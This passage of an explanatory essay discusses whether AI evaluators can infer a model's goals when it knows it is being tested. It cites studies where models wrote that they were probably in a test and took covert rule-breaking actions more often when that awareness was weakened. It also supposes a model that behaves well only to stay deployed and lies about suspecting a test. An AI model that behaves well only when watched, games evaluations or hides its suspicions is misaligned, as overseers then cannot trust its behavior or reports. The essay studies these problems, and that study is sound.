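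Even if the auditor could establish beyond doubt that the assistant believed it was in a test, he would not know why it behaved well. It might want its patients to be healthy, and treat them equally well when nobody is watching. Or it might want the hospital to keep using it, and behave well because it knows the auditor will report what he sees. In the test, both assistants would have the same belief and act the same way, so the auditor could not infer the assistant's goal from that belief.

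Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that this could make the more dangerous AI look better. He thinks present models mostly focus on the task in front of them and may cheat at it in ways that testers notice. A model that wanted above all to be widely deployed would do whatever it took to look well-behaved in every test. Training would then reward this behavior and might make the model more capable without correcting its goal.

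Bad behaviour in a test is ambiguous as well. If an assistant neglects a patient it knows is invented, the reason may be that it doesn't care about patients or that this one doesn't exist.

Researchers can separate the explanations by changing the belief and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training made such actions much rarer but didn't eliminate them. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. So at least some of the good behaviour seems to have depended on the models' belief that they were being tested.

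Later that month, Anthropic described a similar experiment on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often.

These results make it less likely that the models behaved well only because they wanted to, but they don't identify what else the models wanted. A model might behave better in tests to avoid a penalty, to please whoever is testing it, or because it takes a test as a sign that it should follow the rules strictly. Suppressing activity inside a network may also disturb more than one belief. If it made the model generally more careless, for example, covert actions might increase even if the model had never cared whether anyone was watching.

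The auditor could therefore learn something about the assistant's goals by comparing its behavior when it believes he is watching with its behavior when it believes he isn't. He would first have to be confident that he had changed that belief and little else. He couldn't rely on the assistant's word for this, because an assistant that suspected a test would have a reason to deny it.
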